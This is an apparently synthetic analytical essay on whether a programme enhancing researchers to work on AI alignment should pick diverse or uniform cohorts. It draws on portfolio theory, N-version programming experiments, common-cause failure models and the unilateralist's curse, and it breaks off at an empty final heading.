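# Diverse cohorts versus monocultures in selecting people for cognitive enhancement

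## Enhancing people to solve AI alignment, and the choice of whom to enhance

Cognitive enhancement means making people substantially more intelligent, or producing people who are more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI want to enhance a group of researchers, who would then work out how to build such AI safely. Such a programme has to choose its cohort, the people it enhances. They could be very different from one another or much alike. If computers could one day run a working model of a person's brain, the programme could also copy one person many times. The choice matters because enhancement might change what people want as well as what they can do, and nobody knows how often that would happen, or to whom.

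### The case for smarter researchers

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who built them. Many researchers hope that solving it would prevent a catastrophe in which AI escapes human control. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, treats that hope as contested and the question of whose values an AI should follow as under-examined.

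Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers cannot tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare this to alchemy. Believing that you can turn lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing how, yet the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Researchers in most sciences can recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone.

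They think handing the problem to an AI does not avoid this. An AI able to solve it would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and its human overseers could not check the answer. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point where an idea they expect to work does work. The hoped-for gain is therefore largely better calibration, a closer match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Whether calibration improves with intelligence at that level is uncertain and can only be guessed at, since there is no one to test.

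In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement and writes as TsviBT, sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. A later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, adds a general reason to expect greater intelligence to favour safety. Good outcomes are harder to reach than bad ones, so building a safe AI takes more understanding than building just any AI. Trial and error cannot replace that understanding when the first failure is fatal.

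TsviBT also collects the opposing arguments, without endorsing all of them, in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). Enhanced people might work on making AI more powerful, where experiments give quick feedback and many people can usefully work at once. Alignment research has fewer of these advantages, and it may depend more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests do not measure.

A reader replying to the forum post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) pointed out that a person enhanced as an embryo would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point. They do not think enhancement can run alongside AI development, and they want governments to shut down the AI companies first, to give many enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. For anyone who thinks such a halt is unlikely, the choice of cohort is a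 question conditional on the halt happening.

### The routes to enhancement

In embryo selection, a clinic scores the DNA of several embryos for variants associated with intelligence, and the parents choose one with a high score. Germline editing would write such variants into the cells from which a baby develops. Adult gene editing would put them into a living person's brain cells. TsviBT's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain from adult editing is two or three standard deviations. Brain implants would use electrodes to link parts of one brain, or to link a brain to another brain or to lab-grown tissue. Drugs are the most familiar method, but TsviBT considers existing ones far too weak. Brain emulation, which remains hypothetical, would scan a person's brain and run a computer model of it that thinks and acts as that person would.

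Only embryo selection is sold with intelligence among its advertised benefits, and it is a weak tool. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says that genetic scores predict about 10% of the variation in a trait on average, and that the method is better suited to people who can supply at least ten viable embryos. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine opposed such screening in December 2025 because the evidence so far did not support its accuracy, safety or clinical value. TsviBT is much more hopeful about stronger germline methods. According to *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025), the main obstacle to these methods is getting an engineered cell into the right chemical state to grow into a healthy baby.

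*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) presents a model in which brain-machine interfaces alone cannot raise intelligence past a certain level, and going further requires added brain tissue. No one has tested this experimentally.

### Would enhanced people keep their values?

A programme that makes a few people far more capable than everyone else should be sure of what those people want. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger from enhanced humans is modest because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us, whereas an AI may share neither, even if it is trained to sound human. Enhanced humans would also need only enough ability to design a superintelligence properly, without becoming superintelligent themselves.

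They say that people entrusted with a task may still pursue their own interests instead, a weaker problem that affects any joint human effort. They expect this to be manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic from the start, if the programme raises their intelligence slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They also call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. On a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they claim only that humans seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic.

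The point about architecture seems right but limited, since every tyrant in history had a human brain. The argument therefore depends mostly on the conditions, which suit some enhancement methods much better than others. A programme can check whether an adult has behaved generously for twenty years, but an embryo has no record, and enhancing embryos "slowly" could only mean over generations. Yet germline engineering is the method TsviBT expects to work, so a programme seeking the largest gains might end up choosing parents instead of colleagues. Emulation would preserve the track record of a known adult, but TsviBT considers altered or alien values much more likely there than with the other methods, partly because the deep brain structures most involved in values vary more and would be harder to model.

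Others are less confident that being human is a safeguard. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. The reader who raised the time objection also thought "unaligned" superintelligent humans might be the greater risk, because of human emotion and tribalism. TsviBT, who favours enhancement, warns in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that a minority with sole access to a powerful technology might start "morally deviating".

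They fear what can be called value divergence, a lasting change during or after enhancement that sets a person's aims against the programme's purpose. A treatment that dulled empathy could cause it, as could years of power and flattery, or a chain of reasoning that no unenhanced colleague could follow or correct. Someone who hid bad intentions at the interview has not diverged, because the selectors misjudged intentions that never changed. A researcher who makes an honest mistake has not diverged either. Observers may find it hard to tell these cases from divergence.

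In a harder case, an enhanced person might reject the programme's aims because the aims were wrong. That still counts as divergence under the definition, since divergence is measured against the programme's aims, whether or not they are good.

### Three kinds of difference

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how many people to enhance and how alike they should be. A recommendation to choose a diverse group means little unless it specifies how the members should differ. People can differ in their values (what they ultimately want and what they would refuse to do), their background (such as nationality, religion, class or sex), and their ways of thinking (their training, their assumptions and the method they try first when stuck).

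*Why differences make a difference* (Jehn, Northcraft and Neale, 1999), a study of 92 workgroups, makes a similar distinction between informational diversity (differences in education and experience), social category diversity and value diversity. According to Stanford GSB (1999), the business school where Neale taught, the study found that informational differences stirred useful debate about the task, while demographic differences sometimes led to personal friction. Differences in values and goals produced both, and were potentially the most damaging. If that pattern holds for enhanced researchers, a programme that recruits for "diversity" in general could get the harmful kind instead of the useful kind.

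A cohort can easily be diverse in one way but not in others. Suppose a programme recruits one mathematician from each of nine countries, all through a charity whose members pledge to give away half their income and believe that future generations matter as much as the present one. The cohort would look varied, but its members would hold nearly the same values, and since they all trained as mathematicians, they may well approach a problem in the same way.

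Survey evidence suggests that this case is not contrived. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which country of origin explained on average only 2–12% of the variance between individuals in the importance they gave to various values. Let σ² be the total variance in some value and R² the share that country explains. Two random people from different countries then differ by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of √(2σ²), and two from the same country by √(2σ²(1 − R²)). The ratio of the second amount to the first is √(1 − R²), which is 0.99 when R² is 2% and 0.94 when it is 12%, so people from the same country differ in their values almost as much as people from different countries.

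*A New Way to Look at the Data* reports a similar result for age, income, education and religion as well as country. Across a range of psychological measures, the median difference between two groups was about one-twentieth of the largest difference the scale allowed. Groups differed most in their moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters, and differences were larger between countries than between the other kinds of group.

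Hanel and colleagues stress that people may rank an abstract value equally but attach different conduct to it. They cite research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less strongly. A questionnaire could therefore show that a cohort has uniform values even though its members would disagree when faced with a concrete decision. The findings also come from broad populations and student samples, whereas a programme would be choosing a handful of very unusual people.

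### Three cohorts of nine

Three designs illustrate the choice. A programme could enhance nine people from one trusted background, perhaps members of a single research community who have known one another for years. It could instead enhance nine people from different backgrounds, and would then have to decide separately whether they should also differ in values or ways of thinking. If brain emulation were available, it could emulate one trusted person and run nine copies.

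The nine copies are the extreme case of a monoculture, a group whose members are so alike that they tend to fail in the same way. The word comes from farming, where a blight that kills one plant can kill a whole field of the same variety. Nine people from one background may also be a monoculture, depending on whether something they share causes them to fail.

The argument for a diverse cohort is that it is a hedge, since nobody can predict which sort of person enhancement will corrupt. If it corrupts people of a certain temperament, and the programme chose all nine members for that temperament, the programme may lose all nine at once and have no one left to raise the alarm. In a more varied cohort, some members would probably keep their original aims and notice that the others had changed.

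A varied cohort might also help before anything has gone wrong, because colleagues with different assumptions question steps that like-minded ones let pass. TsviBT worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that a cohesive early cohort would question less. Stanford GSB describes an experiment that gives this worry some support. Groups of two friends and a stranger tried to solve a murder mystery in which one member held a vital clue. The groups shared information best when the stranger held the clue. The researchers guessed that a friend with the clue played it down to avoid standing apart from the other friend. A varied cohort may also search more widely, trying approaches that people with the same education would not think of.

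The opposing worry is that a diverse cohort could split into factions, subgroups that share aims and act together against other subgroups. People who want different things have something to fight over, and enhancement would raise the stakes and make each of them a more formidable opponent. They might withhold results or recruit allies outside the programme. This could happen without anyone's values changing, because the members disagreed from the start. Widening the search for candidates may also mean taking people whom the selectors know less well, and a single dangerous member with such abilities might be enough to cause serious harm. On this view, nine people who already trust one another, or nine copies of someone with a long record of decency, are worth the loss of variety.

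Research on ordinary teams gives the worry some support. *What Differences Make a Difference?* (2005), a review of that research, weighs the hope that varied perspectives improve a team's work against the finding that diversity creates social divisions, and concludes that most of the evidence favours the more pessimistic view. But the hedging argument is about avoiding a shared disaster, which studies of team performance don't usually measure. A diverse cohort could be safer even if it quarrelled more and worked more slowly.

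Very little has been written on this exact choice. TsviBT mentions a cohesive cohort in a few lines of a long list of possible harms, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention the candidates' character in part of a sentence. Much of the argument has to come from other fields, such as the mathematics of voting and the study of teams, and their findings often apply only loosely. For example, Jehn and colleagues studied work teams at a relocation company, where the measures of success included whether deliveries arrived on time.

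## How much risk a larger group removes when its members resemble one another

The hedging argument for a diverse cohort resembles the standard advice to investors to spread their savings over many companies, so that one bankruptcy cannot ruin them. Economists have worked out how much protection this gives. The same mathematics gives a rough estimate of how much safer twenty enhanced people are than one, and how much of that safety is lost when the twenty are alike.

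### Why diversification has a limit

In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz pointed out that investors who cared only about returns would put all their money into the security with the highest expected return. Sensible investors don't do this, so they must also dislike variance, the average squared distance of the possible results from their mean.

Spreading money across companies reduces variance because one may have a good year when another has a bad one. Markowitz rejected an older theory that enough spreading would make the result almost certain, because returns on different securities are "too intercorrelated". A recession hurts most companies at once, and owning more of them does not protect against that. He called this limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976). If a portfolio's holdings tend strongly to move together, its results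 will vary widely however many holdings it has.

The 1952 paper also allows for an exception. If one security had a much higher expected return and a lower variance than all the others, the investor should buy only that security. The argument for copying one person is roughly the same, that one candidate is so much more trustworthy than anyone else that every further member would add risk to the cohort.

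### The calculation for a cohort

Suppose that enhancement shifts each member's values along some scale, for instance in how readily they would risk strangers' lives for a good cause. The shifts are random and have a mean of zero. Each has variance s², and any two members' shifts have correlation r. To get the variance of the group's average shift, add the n individual variances of s² to the n(n − 1) covariances of rs², one for each ordered pair of members, and divide by n². The result is

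s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Enlarging the group shrinks only the second term. With 20 members, 5% of s² remains when r is 0, and 33.5% remains when r is 0.3. When r is 1, all of it remains, so a group of 20 carries the same risk as a single member.

A group's effective number is how many fully independent members would give the same variance. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 3 for 20 members with a correlation r of 0.3.

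| Correlation r | Effective number, 9 members | Effective number, 20 members | Upper limit for any group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A group whose members have a correlation of r with one another is never worth more than 1/r independent people. Nine people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth five independent ones, which is more than any number of people with a correlation of 0.3. Once a programme has a handful of members, it would probably gain more from lowering the correlation than from recruiting more of the same sort of person. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that several dependent sources of information are likewise worth a smaller number of independent ones. According to their abstract, the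 value of each extra source can fall very rapidly.

None of the correlations in the table comes from data on enhanced people, because nobody has enhanced such a cohort. The value r = 0.3 is only an illustration.

The calculation also assumes that the shifts average zero, which may be its most doubtful assumption. If enhancement moves everyone by an amount m in the same direction, the expected square of the group's average shift becomes m² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. Neither adding members nor choosing members whose reactions are less correlated reduces m². If a treatment makes everybody more impatient with people who think slowly, a cohort of Quakers, soldiers and Confucian scholars would still become more impatient, each from a different starting point. To protect against this, a programme would need to use more than one treatment or keep comparing the members with untreated people.

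### Where values differ from investments

An investor owns the whole portfolio, so a gain on one holding offsets a loss on another. The values of a group's members offset each other only if the members pool their decisions. If one member has become too reckless and another too timid, a vote or a negotiation might bring them to a sensible middle course, provided one exists. If each can act alone, the average hardly matters, because the most reckless member can decide what happens. Whether the portfolio formula applies therefore depends on the group's decision rule, such as a majority vote or a veto for every member.

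Unlike shares, people can notice when their colleagues have changed. The difference between two members' shifts has variance 2s²(1 − r). If their shifts were independent, two colleagues who began in agreement would typically end up about 1.4s apart, and might well ask what had happened. If r were 1, they would still agree perfectly, and comparing members of the cohort would not reveal that anything was wrong. The portfolio formula leaves out this chance of noticing a change, so it understates the value of low correlation to a cohort whose members watch one another.

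Investors also have decades of prices from which to estimate correlations, yet Markowitz still thought they should adjust the statistics using the judgement of practical people. An enhancement programme would have no such data and would have to rely on judgement alone.

Small shifts matter less to a programme than members going badly wrong, and such all-or-nothing events need a slightly different calculation. Let each member have probability p of diverging in this way, and let r be the correlation between these events. The probability that two members both diverge is then p² + rp(1 − p). If p is 5%, this is 0.25% when the members are independent and about 1.7% when r is 0.3, nearly seven times as much. Software engineers have tested whether all-or-nothing failures are independent, using programs rather than people.

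### An experiment with 27 programmers

In N-version programming, N people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the programs and takes the majority's answer. The method depends on the programs rarely failing on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the programs fail independently.

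Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

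Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but false at the limited precision their programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' grasp of numerical analysis and geometry rather than the specification. About half of the faults they found occurred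 in two or more programs.

The programmers' backgrounds did little to predict which of them would make the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The students' earlier degrees ranged from mathematics to biology, and their computing experience ranged from none to more than ten years. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

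The experiment cannot be used to estimate how correlated failures would be among enhanced researchers, because writing a faulty program is very different from losing one's values. But it does show that people's failures can be correlated even if they have never spoken to each other. Keeping the members of a cohort apart would therefore not be enough to make their failures independent.

### The dispute over the experiment

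Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They said its programming process was casual, its problem small and its testing inadequate. Their later study, which used stricter rules, had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification determined so much of the design that the finished programs were nearly the same. They also cited a NASA-led group that had already tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had rejected independence too.

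Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the correlation of faults as debatable. Lyu had been one of the original critics. However, the evidence clearly supports Knight and Leveson's narrower finding that separately written programs do not fail independently.

The value of redundancy is harder to estimate when failures are not independent. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several diverse versions are still more reliable than one excellent version. The Knight and Leveson data give this some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a majority vote among three of the 27 programs failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single program.

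Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual programs improved, but Littlewood and colleagues disagreed. In the Knight and Leveson data, the advantage did tend to grow when they removed the worst programs from the calculation. In the NASA data, it tended to shrink. Voting cut failures 64-fold under conditions in which single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about twofold where they failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the dependence can change in either direction and has to be measured.

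Stricter screening of candidates leaves the same uncertainty. It should make each member less likely to diverge, but any remaining divergence might be either more correlated between members or less.

The most recent repetition used AI coding agents instead of students. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

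Most of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times alone. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, apparently because many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), another study of AI-written code, also found that voting gave less than half the benefit that independent failures would have allowed.

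The same would apply to a cohort that votes. It could outvote one mistaken member, but voting would do little to stop a mistake that most members shared.

### How engineers model common causes

Reliability engineers use the term common cause for a single event or flaw that disables several supposedly separate parts. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

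In the beta-factor model, the simplest calculation, a fraction β of each part's failure probability p comes from causes that make every part fail at once. The probability that all n parts fail is then about βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. If nine cohort members each had an independent 5% chance of diverging, the chance of all nine diverging would be about one in 500 billion. If only a tenth of each member's risk comes from a common cause, the chance is one in 200. The second term is then negligible, so enlarging the cohort to ten or even a hundred members would make almost no difference.

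A model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explains why failures coincide even when nothing connects the people involved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set it out as follows. Every situation x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program would fail in it. Two programs chosen independently both fail in situation x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all situations, the probability that both fail is

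E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance. Assuming independence means keeping the first term and dropping the second. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult, so in practice the two programs will fail together more often than independence predicts. In a small example that Littlewood and colleagues work through, a single program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. Independence would have predicted 0.0034%.

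For a cohort, the situation could be a treatment's side effects, a flattering public or an opportunity to seize power, and its difficulty would be the share of candidates it would corrupt. Suppose one in ten possible treatments would corrupt half of the people who received it, the rest are harmless, and nobody knows which kind the programme has. Each member then has a 5% chance of being corrupted. The chance that two members are both corrupted is 2.5%, ten times what it would be if their risks were independent, even if they come from different continents and have never met.

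Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions deliberately developed by different methods, A and B. The covariance of the two difficulty functions, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), then replaces the variance. It is small if versions developed by method A tend to fail in mostly different situations from those developed by method B. If it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence would predict, although Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real system.

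Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, a designer with several methods should spread the versions over them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, a two-two-one split is better than three-one-one. The result applies to systems that work as long as any one version works, so it suits a cohort that needs at least one unchanged member to raise the alarm. The result does not always hold for majority votes. The methods must also be about equally good, because a programme that gave half its members a much riskier treatment for variety could end up worse off than if it had given everyone the safest one.

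It would be hard to find out whether any of this had worked. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. They were writing about software, which engineers can run millions of times, whereas an enhancement programme would have only one cohort and perhaps a few people from earlier trials.

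### What would make enhanced people diverge together

The most obvious common cause of failure is the enhancement method itself. The NASA group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, distinguishes wear from design faults. Parts wear out at different times, so spares help a great deal, but they may not help as much with design faults. An infection after brain surgery that damaged one member's judgement would be like wear, and the other members could compensate. A drug that dulled fear in everyone who took it would be like a design fault.

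A method might also change people's interests or values indirectly, by strengthening some mental abilities more than others, as TsviBT notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Dividing the cohort among several methods would help only if the methods really worked differently. Embryo selection and germline editing would probably rely on the same genetic studies to choose variants. If some of those variants also affected empathy, people enhanced by either method would have the same problem.

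The selection test is a less obvious cause of shared weaknesses, since its purpose is to reduce risk. Knight and Leveson suggested that software testing tends to catch one-off mistakes, so an unusually large share of the mistakes that survive are common misconceptions. Selecting people could have a similar effect. A panel that rejected every candidate with visible vanity or a bad temper would be left with candidates whose weaknesses it could not see, and they might well have the same weaknesses, because the same panel had judged them all. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite a later study in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They suspected that people who write tests share the misconceptions of people who write programs. Selectors who think like their candidates would also have difficulty finding the weaknesses those candidates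 share.

Candidates also select themselves. TsviBT says people willing to undergo a controversial enhancement may tend to be reckless, overconfident or dismissive of consensus, and parents who choose it for their children may be too. Recruiting from more countries would not remove this tendency, because the cohort would still include only people who had agreed to it.

A member's values could change if they followed a persuasive argument to a terrible conclusion, for instance that the cohort must take control of a government to prevent a disaster. People who had learned from the same teachers what a good argument looks like would probably find the same one convincing. Each might reach that conclusion alone, much as the students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes in geometry.

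### A cohort that becomes a community

The remaining source of correlation develops after enhancement. TsviBT describes it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, under "Concentration of power". A large early cohort of strongly enhanced people might form a fairly cohesive community. As its members synchronised with one another, their failures would become more correlated, especially their mistakes about advanced AI. People who would otherwise have spread out over many kinds of work might crowd into building AI, and companies racing to train larger systems might deliberately encourage this.

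A cohort whose members all agree might also do less to check their flaws. The public and the members themselves might trust the cohort too much. The members could then be unusually good at persuading society to let them go ahead with AI when it shouldn't.

The argument is plausible. As members come to agree, the effective number of members falls, while their agreement looks more impressive to outsiders. If twenty brilliant people all say a plan is safe, the public will be inclined to count twenty opinions, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they are worth about three independent opinions.

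But TsviBT gives no evidence for this harm, and does not endorse every harm on the list. The essay also assumes that enhancement is open to everyone, whereas a small programme whose members all worked in one building would probably become cohesive much faster.

TsviBT suggests that persecution might make enhanced people antisocial, nihilistic or reckless. Persecution would affect all of them at once, so it would be another shared cause of such behavior, and it would also give them a reason to rely on one another.

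Keeping the members apart would be a crude remedy, because it would not undo their shared training and would prevent conversations in which they might correct each other. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, Boeing decided against using diverse software in its 777 airliner because that would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, and such communication is an important defence against errors. The members might do better to form their judgements separately and compare them afterwards, although this would do nothing about friendships and loyalties formed outside work.

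### What has to differ

A cohort works as a hedge only if whatever corrupts one member leaves some of the others unharmed. The members therefore need to differ in how exposed they are to the possible causes of divergence, or in how susceptible they are to them. Nationality, religion and profession matter only as far as they affect exposure or susceptibility.

Suppose nine people from nine countries take the same drug, pass the same interview and spend the next five years in the same institute, while nine people from one town receive three different treatments, face three separate panels and keep their own friends and employers. The group from one town may well have the lower correlation, even though it looks far less diverse. In the software experiments, shared failures occurred despite the 3,000 miles between the two universities and, in the later repetition, despite differences in programming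 language and AI company.

Differences in background can still help. If the danger is a seductive argument that depends on a particular moral outlook, someone who has never held that outlook may be harder to persuade. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian would probably not fall for the same case for sacrificing a million people. But their disagreement might offer no protection against a drug that weakens everyone's conscience.

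A programme could list the causes it can foresee and ask which members each one would spare. A mixture of backgrounds is a reasonable precaution against causes that nobody has thought of, but the programme would have no good way to estimate how much protection the mixture gave.

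## How group decision rules and rare individuals change the risk

A cohort's risk depends on both its decision rule and how alike its members are. If any member can set off a disaster alone, one member's divergence is enough to cause it, whereas a group that acts only by majority vote can survive several. Depending on the rule, the same nine people can be much more dangerous or much safer than one person, and making them less alike can raise or lower the risk.

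### How many members have to diverge

Suppose each of nine members has a 5% chance of diverging, independently of the others. If one diverged member can cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, compared with 5% for a single enhanced person. If the diverged members need a majority, at least five must diverge, which has about a 0.003% chance, or one in 30,000. If all nine must approve, the chance that diverged members can do harm is negligible. But every member then has a veto, so there is a 37% chance that a diverged member can block something good, such as closing down an unsafe project.

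| Members who must agree before the group acts | Chance that diverged members can cause harm | Chance that they can block good action | Chance of harm with a 2% common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 37% | negligible | 38% |
| Any 2 | 7.1% | negligible | 9.0% |
| Any 3 | 0.8% | negligible | 2.8% |
| 5 (a majority) | 0.003% | 0.003% | 2.0% |
| 7 | negligible | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| All 9 | negligible | 37% | 2.0% |

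If any two members can act, the cohort is still slightly more dangerous than one person, but requiring three makes it about six times safer. Requiring seven votes out of nine would suit a programme where rash action is a greater concern than inaction, since it gives almost all the protection of unanimity without letting one or two members block every decision.

Nine perfect copies of one person either all diverge or all stay loyal, so under every rule they have a 5% risk of causing harm and a 5% risk of blocking good action. They are much safer than nine independent people if one bad member is enough to do either, but about 1,500 times more dangerous if it takes a majority.

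The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that a common cause corrupts everyone. The risk rises from 5% to 6.9% for a single person and for nine copies, and from 0.003% to 2.0% for the cohort under majority rule. A stricter rule or a larger group cannot bring the cohort's risk below 2%, because members who have all diverged in the same way can win any vote.

Splitting the cohort among several methods can lower this floor. Suppose three methods each enhance three members, and each method has its own 2% chance of corrupting all three. The risk under majority rule then falls from 2.0% to about 0.3%. But if any one member can cause the disaster, the risk rises from 38% to 41%, because three methods could go wrong instead of one.

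These figures assume that diverged members all want the same thing. Five members who had diverged in five different directions would not form a majority for anything, so the risk under majority rule may be lower than the table shows. But two or three persuasive diverged members might win over loyal colleagues, which would raise the risk.

A programme's formal rules also do not always determine which row of the table applies. Its charter might require five votes before anyone publishes a result, but a member who remembers the result can disclose it alone. For any harm one person can do alone, the first row applies regardless of the charter. Nine independent members would then each need a risk of about 0.6% for the cohort to be as safe as one person with a risk of 5%.

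### When well-meaning people act alone

A cohort can also do damage when none of its members has diverged. For example, twenty members might each learn of a technique that would help researchers inspect an AI's reasoning but would also help companies build more powerful AI. They might all consider honestly whether the world would be better off knowing about it. If nineteen decide that it would not but the twentieth decides that it would and publishes, the technique becomes public.

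Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

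In their model, N people consider an action whose true value to the common good is V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each acts if their estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. When V is negative, a person correctly holds back with probability F(−V), so the probability that at least one person acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

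Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action is moderately harmful, with V = −1. One person acting alone would mistakenly take the action 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person would take it is about 50% with four people, 79% with nine and 97% with twenty. A majority vote among the nine would approve the action less than 1% of the time.

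The model assumes that everyone is unselfish and makes unbiased estimates. Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about why large groups can judge well. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. When any member can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the highest estimate.

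Diverse thinking therefore lowers or raises the risk depending on the decision rule. Nine people who reasoned identically would act wrongly 16% of the time, the same as one person. If they reasoned independently, they would be much less likely to act wrongly if they decided by vote, but much more likely to if any one of them could act alone.

Vetoes produce the same problem in reverse. In Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if every object in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. If nine people must all approve an action with a true value of +1, there is a 79% chance that at least one will mistakenly block it. A unanimity rule could stop a cohort from doing many useful things even if all its members were loyal.

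### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, until the group no longer acts too often or too seldom. Group members could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may not be enough, because people often still disagree after a full discussion, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.

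Members could also allow for the curse in their own judgement, as sensible bidders do at an auction. These bidders know that the winner has probably overestimated the prize, so they bid below their own estimate. A member could similarly ask how good the action is likely to be, given that everyone else who could take it has decided not to. In one version of the model, where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

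Bostrom and colleagues doubt that ordinary people can do this calculation in practice. Enhanced researchers might do it better, particularly if enhancement improves their calibration, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. But they would still need to know how many others could act and how independent the others' judgements were.

The remaining approach is for members to think what they like but defer to the group when they act. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, although it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. In a five-person version of the model, a majority vote does almost as well as people who know the true value. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together at the Asilomar conference the following year.

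The paper leaves open who should vote. If only three people can take an action and two of them favour it, a majority vote among the three would approve it, even if millions of others would bear the consequences and oppose it. An enhancement cohort might well be in this position, because its members could be the only people able to carry out its plans. A vote among the members would stop a lone enthusiast from acting, but outsiders would still have no say when most of the cohort was wrong.

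### How serious the curse is in practice

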